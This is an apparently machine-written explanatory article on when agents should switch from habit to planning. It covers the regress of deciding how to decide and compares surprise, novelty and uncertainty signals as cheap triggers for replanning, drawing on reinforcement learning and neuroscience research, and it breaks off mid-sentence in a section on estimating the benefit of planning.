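# Surprise and uncertainty signals as cheap triggers for replanning

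## Why deciding whether to plan threatens an infinite regress

An agent, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program, can choose its next action from a stored estimate of how well each action has worked before, or it can plan by working out what each action would lead to now. Planning tends to give better choices but takes longer, so a sensible agent would plan only when the improvement is worth the delay. Judging this also takes work, however, and an agent that thinks hard about whether to plan may save no time or effort. One remedy, which neuroscientists and engineers have both proposed, is to start planning automatically when an easily computed signal indicates that something is surprising, uncertain or unfamiliar.

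### Cached values and planning

In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from reward, a cached value is a single stored number that estimates the reward an action in a given situation will eventually bring. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) contrasts caching with tree search, in which the agent chains together short-term predictions (pressing the lever delivers food, going to the tray then obtains it) until it reaches outcomes it can value. Tree search is the standard example of planning, which means working out an action's value at the time of choice by using a model to predict its consequences. Choosing from cached values is called model-free control, and choosing by planning is called model-based control.

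Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation, but the value doesn't record what the reward was. Daw and colleagues illustrate this with rats that learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then spoils the pellets, for instance by pairing them with illness, and watches whether the rats still press when no pellets arrive. Moderately trained rats press much less, but rats trained extensively on a single lever keep pressing for food they no longer want. Their cached value for pressing dates from when the pellets were good, and nothing has happened at the lever since to change it. Cached values therefore work well only if the long-run values of actions change slowly enough for the stored estimates to keep up, a condition that *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (2025) spells out.

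Planning copes with the spoiled pellets at once because the agent consults the outcome itself, but the number of futures to consider grows exponentially with depth. With four actions available at every step, there are 4 sequences one step ahead and 1,024 five steps ahead. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) points out that this growth rules out full search in all but the smallest environments. Pruning the tree saves time but introduces errors, which Daw and colleagues model as noise that accumulates with every step of the search. The extra effort of planning also does not always improve results. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed that it does not in the task psychologists most often use to tell the two strategies apart.

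### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Russell and Wefald formalized the trade-off in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their value of a computation as the amount by which further thought is expected to improve the decision, minus a penalty for that thought. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and take the action that looks best.

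A driver's choice between two routes to work shows how to calculate the value of thinking before acting. Route A is worth 10 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked, and Route B is always worth 9. The driver believes that A is blocked with probability 0.05. Without checking, the driver should take A, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. Now suppose the driver can first work out whether A is open from memory, using facts such as the date and last month's notice about roadworks. The driver then takes A if it is open and B if it is blocked, for an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9 = 9.95. The check improves the decision by 0.45. If the time it takes is worth 0.3, the net gain is 0.15, so the driver should check.

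The 0.45 comes entirely from the five mornings in a hundred when the check changes the driver's choice. On the other ninety-five, the driver spends 0.3 confirming the habitual choice. Whether checking is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the 0.05 probability of a blockage. As long as A remains the better choice without checking, the check improves the decision by nine times that probability, so it breaks even at 1 in 30. If the probability were 0.02, the improvement would be 0.18 and the driver would lose 0.12 by checking.

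### How the regress arises

The driver may have guessed the 0.05, in which case the calculation is only as accurate as the guess. Or the driver may have worked it out carefully, which takes time that the calculation didn't include.

Suppose the driver suspects that closures cluster. On half of all mornings the probability of a blockage is 0.02, and on the other half, when the gas company is digging, it is 0.08. The average is still 0.05. Checking the route loses 0.12 on the quiet mornings and gains 0.42 on the digging mornings, so a driver who always checks gains 0.15 on average, as before. A driver who first finds out whether the gas company is digging, and checks the route only if it is, gains half of 0.42, or 0.21, on average. That is an improvement of 0.06, before subtracting the effort of finding out. Finding out is worthwhile if that effort amounts to 0.02, but not if it amounts to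 0.1. But this conclusion depends on the 0.02, the 0.08 and the even split, which the driver also had to get from somewhere.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes the regress as a series of decision problems. In the driver's case, D0 is the choice between routes. D1 adds ways of making that choice, such as checking for closures, and D2 adds ways of choosing whether and how to check. The reason for moving from D0 to D1 was that D0 leaves out the effort of solving it, but so does every later problem. Thorstad adds that the effort rises quickly with each level while the benefits soon shrink. For the driver, checking could improve the decision by up to 0.45, while thinking about whether to check could improve it by up to 0.06 and requires estimating more quantities. The driver still needs to work out where to stop, because finding the level at which the benefit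 no longer justifies the effort takes another calculation of the same sort.

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with a remark that the statistician Savage made in 1967. Under the standard theory of rational choice, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without running into paradox. In Lipman's example, an agent can take either $100 or f(1) dollars, where f(1) might be 0 if a particular 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it is not. The agent knows the definition of f but not which option is better. It could compute f(1) or try to approximate it. If it is unsure how hard the computation will be, it could first buy a book of algorithms. Each way of removing an uncertainty is a new option that the agent may also be uncertain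 about.

Lipman criticized economists for explaining imperfect choices by saying that thinking takes effort, and then assuming that people pick the best possible way of thinking. If choosing an action well is hard, choosing a decision procedure well should be hard too. Lipman went on to argue that the series of decisions about how to decide, properly interpreted, converges. The philosopher Hanti Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, starts from the fact that people stop at some finite point, and asks what makes it rational to stop there.

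### What optimal metareasoning would cost

Computer scientists call reasoning about how much to reason metareasoning. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) adds up the time spent carrying out a solution, the time spent planning how to solve the problem, and the time spent deciding how to divide effort between the two. It treats the last of these as a small constant, because in its models a formula gives the answer. In one case, the quality of an answer approaches 1 as 1 − e^(−kt), with k = 0.1, and each second of delay subtracts 0.04 from the answer's value. The best time to stop is after 9.16 seconds of work, and calculating this takes a hundredth of a second. If the penalty for delay doubles, the best time to stop is after 2.23 seconds. The calculation is this quick only because k and the penalty are given. An agent that had to estimate afresh how fast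 thinking would improve each answer would also have to decide how long to spend on that estimate, and the regress would return.

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, asked how hard it is in general to decide whether to plan. One of their motivating cases is a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. The rover has a planning program whose recommendations improve the longer it runs, and at every step the rover either follows the current recommendation or spends the step planning while the world changes. Lin and colleagues describe each moment by the state of the world together with the internal state of the planning program. Choosing between planning and acting then becomes a Markov decision process, a problem defined by states, actions, transition probabilities and costs, just as the original planning problem is. They proved that solving this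 larger problem optimally is at most polynomially harder than running the planner on the original one, which means the extra effort is bounded by a fixed power of the planner's running time and does not grow exponentially.

The method in the proof, however, runs the planning program to the end, records every state the program passes through, and only then works out when the agent should have stopped, so the agent has already done all the planning that stopping early would have saved. Lin and colleagues do not show that every method must work this way, but they cannot exclude it without further assumptions about the planner. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will progress. An agent without that knowledge has to learn it, which is harder still. Since even efficient metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than the planning it regulates, the agent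 must also decide how to divide its time between the two. This is a meta-metareasoning problem, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it leads to "an unbounded nested sequence of ever-costlier reasoning problems".

They used an approximation instead. Their program assumes that the agent will think for at most one more step, and it predicts the benefit of that step from how much the last one helped. In a simulated grid world with winds, where the agent's initial rule of thumb performed about ten times worse than the best policy, this beat every simpler scheme they tried, including planning for a well-chosen fixed time and then acting. It gained much less in a world where the wind carried the agent away from its goal while it thought. The program needs a record of past improvement to make its prediction, so it always has the agent think in states that have no record. In some runs the wind kept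 carrying the agent into such states, where it stopped to think and drifted further off.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measures this overhead in current AI agents. It tests a controller for language-model agents that reviews progress, lists possible next steps and weighs them against the remaining budget before assigning any work. The controller's own calls to the model count against that budget. The paper compares it with a simpler agent that picks each step in a single call, on a benchmark in which agents reconstruct software from its documentation and a runnable copy. With Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, the deliberating agent scored 56.6% and the simpler one 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the deliberating agent led by 67.2% to 65.3%. Deliberate control can evidently be worth its overhead on a long job, but the two agents also store their history differently,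 so the whole difference cannot be attributed to deliberation.

### The same problem in the brain

Neuroscientists encountered the regress while asking why people and animals so often act on habit when thinking would serve them better. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, define the net value of a decision process as the value of the outcome it leads to, minus the cost of the resources it uses. Most of that cost is opportunity cost, the value of what the same time and attention could have achieved elsewhere. Computing these costs and benefits exactly, they write, raises a problem of infinite regress. This is particularly awkward because the purpose of the calculation was to find out whether a simpler computation would be enough.

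One proposal is that the brain uses two rough stand-ins to judge whether thinking is worthwhile. The average reward rate, a running average of reward per unit of time, stands in for the reward given up by stopping to think, which is larger in rich surroundings. Controllability stands in for the benefit of thinking. One measure of it is the gap between the reward for the best action and the reward for an action picked at random. If the gap is small, choosing carefully gains little. In a deliberately simplified summary, the net benefit of control is roughly controllability minus average reward.

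An agent can learn its average reward and general sense of control from ordinary experience, so estimating them takes little computation. Boureau and colleagues acknowledge that average reward treats thinking as all or nothing, so it cannot determine how much working memory to commit, and that it ignores investments whose benefits come later. A more important limit for deciding when to plan is that both quantities describe the surroundings over a long period and provide little information about the current choice. The driver's average reward and sense of control will be much the same on a quiet morning as on a morning with digging, so they can make the driver more or less inclined to check overall but cannot identify the mornings when checking is worthwhile. Boureau and colleagues expect more specific quantities, such as uncertainty about a particular action's value, to refine the estimate.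 They list as an open question how the brain estimates the difference in reward between competing controllers.

Any solution has to meet a condition stated by Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, which tested how people divide control between habit and planning. Arbitration, the process that decides which of two controllers governs behaviour, must not take so much computation that it cancels the saving from using the less demanding controller. The margin can be small. Suppose planning takes effort equivalent to 0.3 units of reward, and improves the outcome by 1 unit at one choice in ten and by nothing at the other nine. An agent that always plans does worse than one that never plans, by 0.2 per choice on average. An agent that plans at exactly the right moments gains 0.7 once in every ten choices, or 0.07 per choice on average. The effort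 of recognising those moments can therefore be at most 0.07 per choice, because the agent has to check at all ten choices. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) imposes the same condition on artificial agents that can either react or plan, requiring that whatever information feeds the decision be "computable without search".

### Triggers

A trigger is a signal with a threshold that starts planning without any further decision. *Interrupting behaviour* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2018) simulates a similar mechanism in a rat that feeds where a hawk arrives with probability 0.01 at each time step. Each deliberate decision carries a small penalty. If the rat cannot interrupt itself, its best policy is still to decide again almost as often as possible, because a long commitment to feeding could be fatal. If the poor-quality cues available while feeding can interrupt the meal, the best policy is to commit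 to long bouts of feeding and decide again only when interrupted. The simulation assumes that interruptions carry no penalty, and the benefit depends on any such penalty being much smaller than that of a decision.

The driver could also use a trigger, such as checking for closures whenever the previous day's journey took at least ten minutes longer than expected. Applying this rule takes one subtraction and one comparison, and the driver doesn't have to estimate the value of checking. But someone or something still had to choose the ten-minute threshold, and it is disputed whether the trigger ends the regress or only moves it to that choice.

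Any such rule needs to take little effort to apply and to trigger planning when planning would help. It can fail at the second task through misses or false alarms. A miss happens on the first morning of new roadworks, when the driver does not check because yesterday's journey was normal, and runs into the closure. A false alarm happens on the morning after a slow journey behind a funeral procession, when the driver checks needlessly. Thorstad describes the control of thought in the same terms and observes that the only way to rule out misses altogether is to think every time. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the stakes. A miss leaves the driver 8.7 worse off, which is the 9 that route B would have brought minus the 0.3 saved by not checking. A false alarm loses only that 0.3, so the driver can accept up to 29 false alarms for every miss avoided. However, no threshold will help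 if the signal is no higher on mornings when the road is blocked than on mornings when it is open.

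## What surprise, novelty and uncertainty signals measure

The driver's rule of checking after a slow journey uses the difference between predicted and actual journey time. This difference is known only after the journey, so it can help with the next morning's drive but not with the one that went wrong. Other signals, such as how little experience the driver has of a street, are available before setting off. When a signal is available and what it measures determine which situations a trigger can catch.

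### Signals that exist only after an outcome

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise in a single framework. The agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the ways its surroundings might work. Given a cue, such as the current situation and the chosen action, the belief assigns a probability to every possible observation. Surprise is a function of the cue, the belief and the observation that follows, so an agent cannot calculate any of the 18 before the observation.

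Absolute prediction error is |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the predicted value and y is the observed one. If a journey is predicted to take 30 minutes and takes 42, the error is 12 minutes. In reward learning, the equivalent is |r − Q(s, a)|, the gap between the reward r and the cached value Q of action a in situation s. When a task has several steps, the agent first adds the discounted value of the next situation to the reward. A model-free controller already has all these numbers, so calculating the error takes very little extra computation. But because the next situation enters the calculation only through its value, an agent that ends up somewhere unexpected registers no error if the new place is worth as much as the one it expected.

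Absolute error also ignores how much journey times normally vary. A 12-minute delay is routine on a road where times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, but remarkable where the standard deviation is 3. Shannon surprise accounts for this variation. It is −ln P(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to observation y after cue x, measured in nats. For a continuous quantity such as time, the formula uses a probability density. If journey times follow a normal distribution, the 12-minute delay gives 3.9 nats on the erratic road and 10.0 on the steady one. If the driver thought a road had a 0.05 chance of being blocked, finding it blocked gives 3.0 nats and finding it open gives 0.05.

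Calculating Shannon surprise requires a model that predicts observations, which a purely model-free agent does not have. Some neuroscientists use the state prediction error instead, which is 1 − P(y | x). Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the two measures always rise together, so a trigger set at 2.3 nats of Shannon surprise fires at the same moments as one set at a state prediction error of 0.9. Absolute error is also equivalent if the model assumes a normal distribution with constant spread, but not if some roads are more erratic than others. Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff (2020) point out in *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals in the Brain* that Shannon surprise has no term for how good or bad an event is. A vintage car parked at the kerb might be more surprising than a blocked road, although it doesn't affect which route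 to take.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes the agent's belief. Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* defines it as the sum, over all the agent's hypotheses M, of P(M | D) × ln[P(M | D) / P(M)], where P(M) is the probability of a hypothesis before the data D arrive and P(M | D) is its probability afterwards. Suppose the quiet and digging mornings, with blockage probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, come in spells of several weeks, and the driver thinks each kind of spell is equally likely. Finding the road blocked raises the driver's probability of digging from 0.5 to 0.8, which is a Bayesian surprise of 0.19 nats. Another driver, who knows that the blockage probability is 0.05 every morning, would find the same blockage just as improbable, with a Shannon surprise of 3.0 nats, but would have a Bayesian surprise of zero because the blockage would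 not change that driver's belief.

Modirshanechi and colleagues swap the old and new beliefs in the formula, which gives 0.22 nats for the first driver. A threshold chosen for one version therefore does not apply to the other.

Bayesian surprise can be easy to compute if the hypotheses are simple. Itti and Baldi applied it to small patches of video and recorded where eight people looked while watching clips of street scenes, television and video games. It predicted their gaze nearly 20% better than the best of five other measures, and 72% of eye movements went to places more surprising than average. This is evidence about attention, not planning. In a richer model, the agent has to hold a distribution of beliefs and revise it before it can measure the revision. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, note that Bayesian surprise results from learning and comes after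 the update.

Modirshanechi and colleagues classify the definitions of surprise by what they measure. Absolute error and Shannon surprise belong to "prediction surprise", and Bayesian surprise belongs to "information gain". "Confidence-corrected surprise" is higher when the agent was more confident in the expectation that was violated. "Change-point detection surprise" measures the evidence that the surroundings have changed, which is what an agent with outdated cached values most needs to know. The main example is the Bayes Factor surprise, which is the probability of the observation under the agent's belief before any experience, divided by its probability under the current belief. If the driver originally gave a blockage a probability of 0.5 and now gives it 0.05, a blocked road has a Bayes Factor surprise of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. If the chance of a blockage on such roads changes on one morning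 in a hundred, this blockage raises the probability of such a change from 0.01 to about 0.09.

An agent can still use an after-the-fact signal to guide later choices. For example, it can keep a running average of its prediction errors. Some accounts of arbitration derive a controller's reliability from such an average.

### Why known randomness should not trigger planning

Every toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair gives −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats of Shannon surprise, whichever way it lands, so a trigger set at 0.5 nats would fire every time. Absolute prediction error is also constant. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5 and the error is always 0.5. Yet the agent's belief about the coin does not change, so Bayesian surprise is zero. Replanning would use computation without any benefit, because more thought cannot improve the prediction of the next toss. Barto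 and colleagues discuss a similar case, a television screen showing random "snow", where each frame is extremely improbable but the viewer soon gets bored.

If a coin's bias is unknown and the agent starts out thinking every bias equally likely, either result of the first toss also has a probability of 0.5 and gives 0.69 nats of Shannon surprise, but it shifts the agent's belief about the bias by 0.19 nats on Itti and Baldi's formula. A plan that the agent made before the toss is now based on an outdated model.

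Subtracting the agent's average expected surprise from a Shannon trigger leaves zero for the fair coin, but it does not fix the trigger for rare events. The driver who knows that the road is blocked on 5% of mornings expects 0.20 nats of surprise on average, so each blockage still exceeds that average by 2.8 nats, even though the driver learns nothing new about the road.

An agent that can state a probability may still benefit from thinking. The driver who gave a probability of 0.05 can settle the question using facts in memory, whereas no fact in memory can settle the next toss of a fair coin. Known odds can still affect a decision, such as how much to bet, but the agent can work that out once and store the answer.

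### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

An agent in a noisy environment has to distinguish ordinary prediction errors from signs of a real change. In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, Yu and Dayan (2005) define expected uncertainty as the known unreliability of predictions in a familiar setting. Unexpected uncertainty arises when a major change in the setting produces observations that strongly violate expectations. Someone who watches the weather forecast knows roughly how often it is wrong, which is expected uncertainty. If the forecasts suddenly become much worse, perhaps because El Niño has begun, the viewer faces unexpected uncertainty and may predict the weather better by looking at the clouds.

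Yu and Dayan simulated a task in which arrows of five colours point left or right before a target appears on one side. Only one colour predicts the side, with a fixed reliability, and from time to time the predictive colour changes without warning. When the trusted arrow points the wrong way, the subject must decide whether it has merely failed again or another colour has taken over. Yu and Dayan propose that the brain chemical acetylcholine (ACh) signals how often the trusted arrow fails, and that norepinephrine (NE) signals doubt about whether it is still the right arrow to trust. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, their simulated learner assumes a change when

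NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh).

The level of doubt needed to infer a change rises with the trusted arrow's known failure rate, so an occasional failure of an unreliable arrow is not mistaken for a change. The threshold is 0.02 if the arrow fails 1% of the time and 0.38 if it fails 30% of the time.

The simulations also produced both kinds of trigger failure. Halving the acetylcholine signal made the learner underestimate the noise and keep detecting changes that had not happened. Halving the norepinephrine signal made it slow to detect one change and caused it to miss the next. The experimental support is less direct. In one earlier study that the model reproduces, rats given a drug to raise norepinephrine learned faster when they had to switch from spatial to visual cues in a maze. A later study of pupil size, *How uncertain are you?*, found sustained dilation with unexpected uncertainty, and found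 that high expected uncertainty makes real changes harder to detect. A threshold that rises with the noise therefore avoids false alarms but misses more real changes.

Yu and Dayan acknowledge that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred, because an agent with a richer model can learn to expect what used to surprise it, as a driver does after noticing that roadworks come every spring. Their acetylcholine signal also mixes ignorance, which shrinks with experience, with randomness that no experience can remove. An agent deciding whether to think needs to separate the two, since thinking can only help with ignorance. *Vigilance, arousal, and acetylcholine* describes the two chemicals as representing uncertainty without calculating it. This leaves open where the calculation happens, and it means the signal could be easy to read even if it is hard to produce.

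### Signals available before acting

Posterior variance measures how uncertain the agent still is about a quantity after seeing its data. Suppose journey times on a road vary around an unknown average with a standard deviation of σ, and the driver starts with no opinion about that average. After n journeys, the posterior variance of the average is σ²/n. If σ is 6 minutes, the posterior standard deviation is 3 minutes after four journeys and 1 minute after 36. Individual journeys still vary with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, but that variation is risk, which the posterior variance of the average excludes. It measures only estimation uncertainty, which the driver can check before choosing a route.

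The formula assumes that the true average never changes, so it depends on how many journeys the driver has made and not on how they went. After 36 normal journeys, the estimate looks as certain as ever on the first morning of new roadworks. A large variance also doesn't show whether further thought could change the choice.

Exact posterior variance is impractical to compute for a large neural network, so engineers often use ensemble disagreement instead. They train several networks on the same task, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and compare the predictions. With K networks, a common measure is (1/K) Σ (fₖ(x) − f̄(x))², where fₖ(x) is the prediction of network k for situation x and f̄(x) is the average prediction. If five networks predict journey times of 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 minutes, the disagreement is 2. If they predict 15, 22, 30, 38 and 45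 minutes, it is about 116, although the average is still 30. The agent has to run all K networks at each decision, and the measure cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. For example, networks trained only on summer journeys may agree closely on a wrong prediction for an icy January morning.

Distance from past data can be computed without making a prediction. A simple version is the smallest value of ‖x − xᵢ‖ over everything in memory, where x is a list of numbers describing the current situation and xᵢ describes a stored one. Searching every memory takes time, so many systems group past situations into clusters and measure the distance to the centre of each. Barto and colleagues describe a situation as novel when it is too far from every existing cluster. Some working gates use the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how much the features normally vary and how they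 vary together.

All such distances depend on which features the agent records. If the agent records a street's width and length but not its surface, the distance between a flooded street and a dry one of the same size is zero. Many engineers treat novelty as low estimated probability, but Barto and colleagues argue that this is not what novelty means. An event that happened only once may have a very low estimated probability and still be familiar, because the agent remembers it well.

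### Novelty without surprise

Suppose the driver turns into a street for the first time. Based on a map and years of driving in similar streets, the driver expects it to be clear with probability 0.98, and it is. The Shannon surprise is −ln 0.98, or 0.02 nats. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) measures novelty as −ln[(C + 1) / (T + S)], where C is the number of visits to this place, T is the total number of visits to all places and S is the number of places. If the driver has made 500 visits in an area of 11 streets, the new street has a novelty of 6.2, and a street with 300 visits has a novelty of 0.5.

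The driver's model of the street was right, so it needs no correction. But the driver has no cached values for the turnings off the street and may have to plan to choose between them. A novelty trigger would fire here, but a surprise trigger would not. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a kitchen without its fridge is novel but not surprising if you already know that the fridge has gone for repair.

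Barto and colleagues raise a difficulty for this distinction. If an agent is always predicting something, it cannot have predicted what it has never met before, so surprise may always accompany novelty. Whether it does depends on how detailed the predictions are. The driver correctly predicted a clear street and was not surprised, but a driver who also tried to predict the colour of every front door would have been.

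Xu and colleagues tested whether novelty and surprise affect people differently. Participants saw an image with four grey disks below it, and clicking on a disk brought up another image. They had to find the shortest path to a goal image, and the experiment ended once they had reached it ten times. Seven of the images formed a path to the goal. At each of these, one disk led to the next image, one left the participant in the same place, and two led to one of three trap images. The only way out of the trap images was back to the start of the path. Two of the fourteen participants quit, leaving twelve for the analysis.

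During the first search, the traps soon became familiar while images near the goal remained rare, so seeking novelty led towards the goal before participants knew where it was. They took 118 clicks on average, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. After the fifth success, the experimenters swapped two images on the path without telling participants. Participants had seen both images before, but moving to or from them now gave unexpected results. The next search took 68 clicks on average.

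Xu and colleagues then compared 13 models of how participants chose. In the first search, their preferred model, which seeks novelty, predicted 51% of individual clicks. The best model that sought uncertain outcomes predicted 46%, and guessing would have predicted 25%. After the swap, only models that included surprise could explain how quickly people adapted. In the preferred model, surprise raised the learning rate for cached values more than eightfold from 0.06. Brain recordings from ten of the participants showed a response to novelty starting about 200 milliseconds after an image appeared and a separate response to surprise at about 300 milliseconds.

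The results support separate roles for novelty and surprise, but they do not show that surprise triggers planning. According to the fitted model, participants seldom used their knowledge of the layout to plan and used it mainly to detect surprising events, which made them revise their cached values faster. The sample was also small, at twelve people. Simulations by Xu and colleagues showed that twelve participants are enough to tell the leading models apart, but not that the findings hold for other people or tasks.

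Novelty can also be a poor guide to what is worth exploring. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that people searching for money were drawn to unfamiliar parts of the environment even when exploring them did not help (*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*).

### What each signal costs and leaves out

An agent pays for its signal at every choice, but pays for planning only when the signal crosses the threshold.

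| Signal | When it is available | What it costs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute prediction error | After the outcome | One subtraction from a stored prediction | How much outcomes normally vary; for reward errors, any change that leaves the value the same |
| Shannon surprise | After the outcome | A model that gives observations probabilities | Whether the event matters to the agent or teaches it anything |
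| Bayes Factor surprise | After the outcome | Probabilities under both the original and the current belief | Whether the change affects the best action |
| Bayesian surprise | After the outcome and the update | A full set of beliefs before and after | Whether the new knowledge bears on the choice |
| Posterior variance | Before acting | Little in a simple model; an approximation in a large network | Changes that the model assumes cannot happen |
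| Ensemble disagreement | Before acting | Training several models and running all of them | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Distance from past data | Before acting | Stored examples or cluster centres, and a search through them | Unrecorded features; new consequences in familiar situations |
| Novelty from visit counts | Before acting | One counter for each situation | Similarity between situations; new consequences in familiar ones |

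## Choosing between habit and planning by comparing uncertainty

Posterior variance is available before an action, so an agent can use it to decide how to choose that action. Daw and colleagues based an influential account of habit on this idea, proposing that the brain has a caching controller and a planning controller, each with a measure of its own uncertainty, and that the more certain one supplies the value of each action.

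### Two controllers and a variance rule

The model covers tasks that end either in a reward or in nothing, so an action's value is the probability that a reward will eventually follow it. For action a in situation s,

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, the sum runs over all such situations, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In a final situation, the value is the probability of finding a reward.

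The agent starts without knowing T or where the rewards are. Each controller therefore keeps a posterior distribution over the value of every action, which gives the probability of each possible value given the agent's experience. The mean of the distribution is the controller's estimate, and the variance is its estimation uncertainty.

The tree-search controller learns which situations follow which actions and where the rewards are, then works through the tree to obtain a distribution over each action's value. The caching controller stores a distribution for each action and adjusts it after each experience toward the one stored for the next situation, so it is slow to use new information. When a rat finds a food pellet in the tray, the cached value of entering the tray rises immediately, but the cached value of pressing the lever, one step earlier, rises only on later presses. In the tree-search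 controller, the same pellet changes the values of both actions at once.

Two further assumptions keep the variances above zero. Both controllers allow for changes in the task, so old experience gradually counts for less and some uncertainty always remains. Each step of the tree search also adds noise to that controller's estimate, while retrieving a cached value adds no such noise.

At each choice, the agent compares the two controllers' variances for every available action and uses the mean from the controller with the smaller variance, even if that mean is the lower of the two. The agent then picks an action by the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing action a is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). A larger β makes the agent more likely to take the action with the highest estimated value. With β = 3 and two actions worth 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks the better one 92% of the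 time. If the value of the better action falls to 0.1, the agent picks each action half the time.

### The devaluation test

The experiment with spoiled pellets is called a devaluation test, and it shows whether habit or planning controls the rat's behaviour. The experimenter can also devalue the pellets by feeding the rats until they are full. Pressing the lever delivers no pellets during the test, because a rat that received spoiled ones could learn a new cached value for the lever, and its behaviour would no longer distinguish habit from planning.

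Daw and colleagues set out to explain the insensitivity of extensively trained rats and two exceptions to it. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods, such as pressing a lever for one and pulling a chain for the other, remain sensitive even after extensive training. Actions close to the reward also tend to remain sensitive, so an extensively trained rat may keep pressing the lever but visit the food tray less. The evidence for the second exception is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues show, the difference was statistically significant only when the analysis combined normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

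Lesion studies support the idea of two separable controllers. Rats can still learn the task after losing the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region linked to habit, but they remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation.

The variance rule can produce all of these behavioural results. The table below shows how, using invented numbers. It assumes that the variance due to ignorance is inversely proportional to relevant experience, that caching needs three times as much experience as tree search to bring that variance equally low, and that each step of search adds 0.008 to the variance. Evaluating a visit to the tray takes one step, and evaluating a lever press takes two.

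| Action and training | Variance of cached value | Variance of planned value | Controller used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, moderate training | 0.060 | 0.020 + 0.016 = 0.036 | Planning |
| Lever press, extensive training | 0.015 | 0.005 + 0.016 = 0.021 | Caching |
| Tray visit, extensive training | 0.015 | 0.005 + 0.008 = 0.013 | Planning |
| Lever press, extensive training, two actions and two foods | 0.030 | 0.010 + 0.016 = 0.026 | Planning |

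Early in training, most of the variance comes from limited experience, and planning controls behavior because it uses that experience better. More training reduces this variance but not the noise from searching, so caching takes control of the lever press. Planning still controls the tray visit, which needs less search. With two actions and two foods, the rat's experience is spread over more possibilities, which increases uncertainty more for the caching controller than for the planning one.

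Daw and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the full equations, averaging over 250 runs for one lever and 1,000 runs for two actions. They were looking for a single principle behind the results and did not try to match the rats' exact rates of pressing. The simulations show that comparing variances would be enough to explain the behaviour, but other rules might explain it too. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about where or how the brain makes the comparison.

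### Why the comparison comes too late to save effort

To apply the rule, the agent needs the variance of the planned value, which it gets from the same search that produces the value. By the time it can compare the two controllers, it has already done the planning. A driver who followed this rule would lose the 0.3 for checking every morning, because they would have to check for closures and work out how reliable the check was before deciding whether to use the result or go by habit.

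The agent therefore uses the rule to choose which estimate to trust, but not to decide whether to spend time computing the planned one. The model represents the burden of planning only as extra noise in the planned value, so the agent still plans even when that noise makes it ignore the result.

Animals seem to stop deliberating as they learn a task. Rats learning a maze often pause at a junction and look down one arm and then the other before they choose, and they do this much less after long training. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, cite this as evidence that trained rats no longer deliberate. They also cite brain imaging studies in which activity moves from prefrontal to motor areas as people practise a movement. If planning ran continuously, as Daw and colleagues assumed, response times would not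 fall with training.

Recordings from single brain cells suggest the same. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when a rat is in a particular location. When the rat pauses at a junction, they sometimes fire in sequence along one of the arms, as if the rat were running down it. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi, 2013) treats these "forward sweeps" as a sign of planning and notes that they vanish as a route becomes habitual, which planning at every choice does not explain.

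Daw and colleagues mention a possible refinement in which a planner searches part of the way and uses cached values for the rest, comparing uncertainties at each stage to decide whether to go further. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) develops a version in which the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead and then relies on cached values. Stopping partway avoids the rest of the search, but the agent must still judge whether the next step is worth taking before it knows what that step will reveal.

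### Estimating the benefit of planning from cached values

Keramati and colleagues use only the habit system to estimate the benefit of planning, which avoids running the planner. The habit system stores a probability distribution for the value of each action, as in the earlier model. The agent uses these distributions to calculate how much it would gain, on average, from learning an action's true value.

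Learning the true value is useful only if it changes the choice. Let Q₁ be the highest cached value and Q₂ the second highest. If the true value of the action that looks best turns out to be q, the gain is

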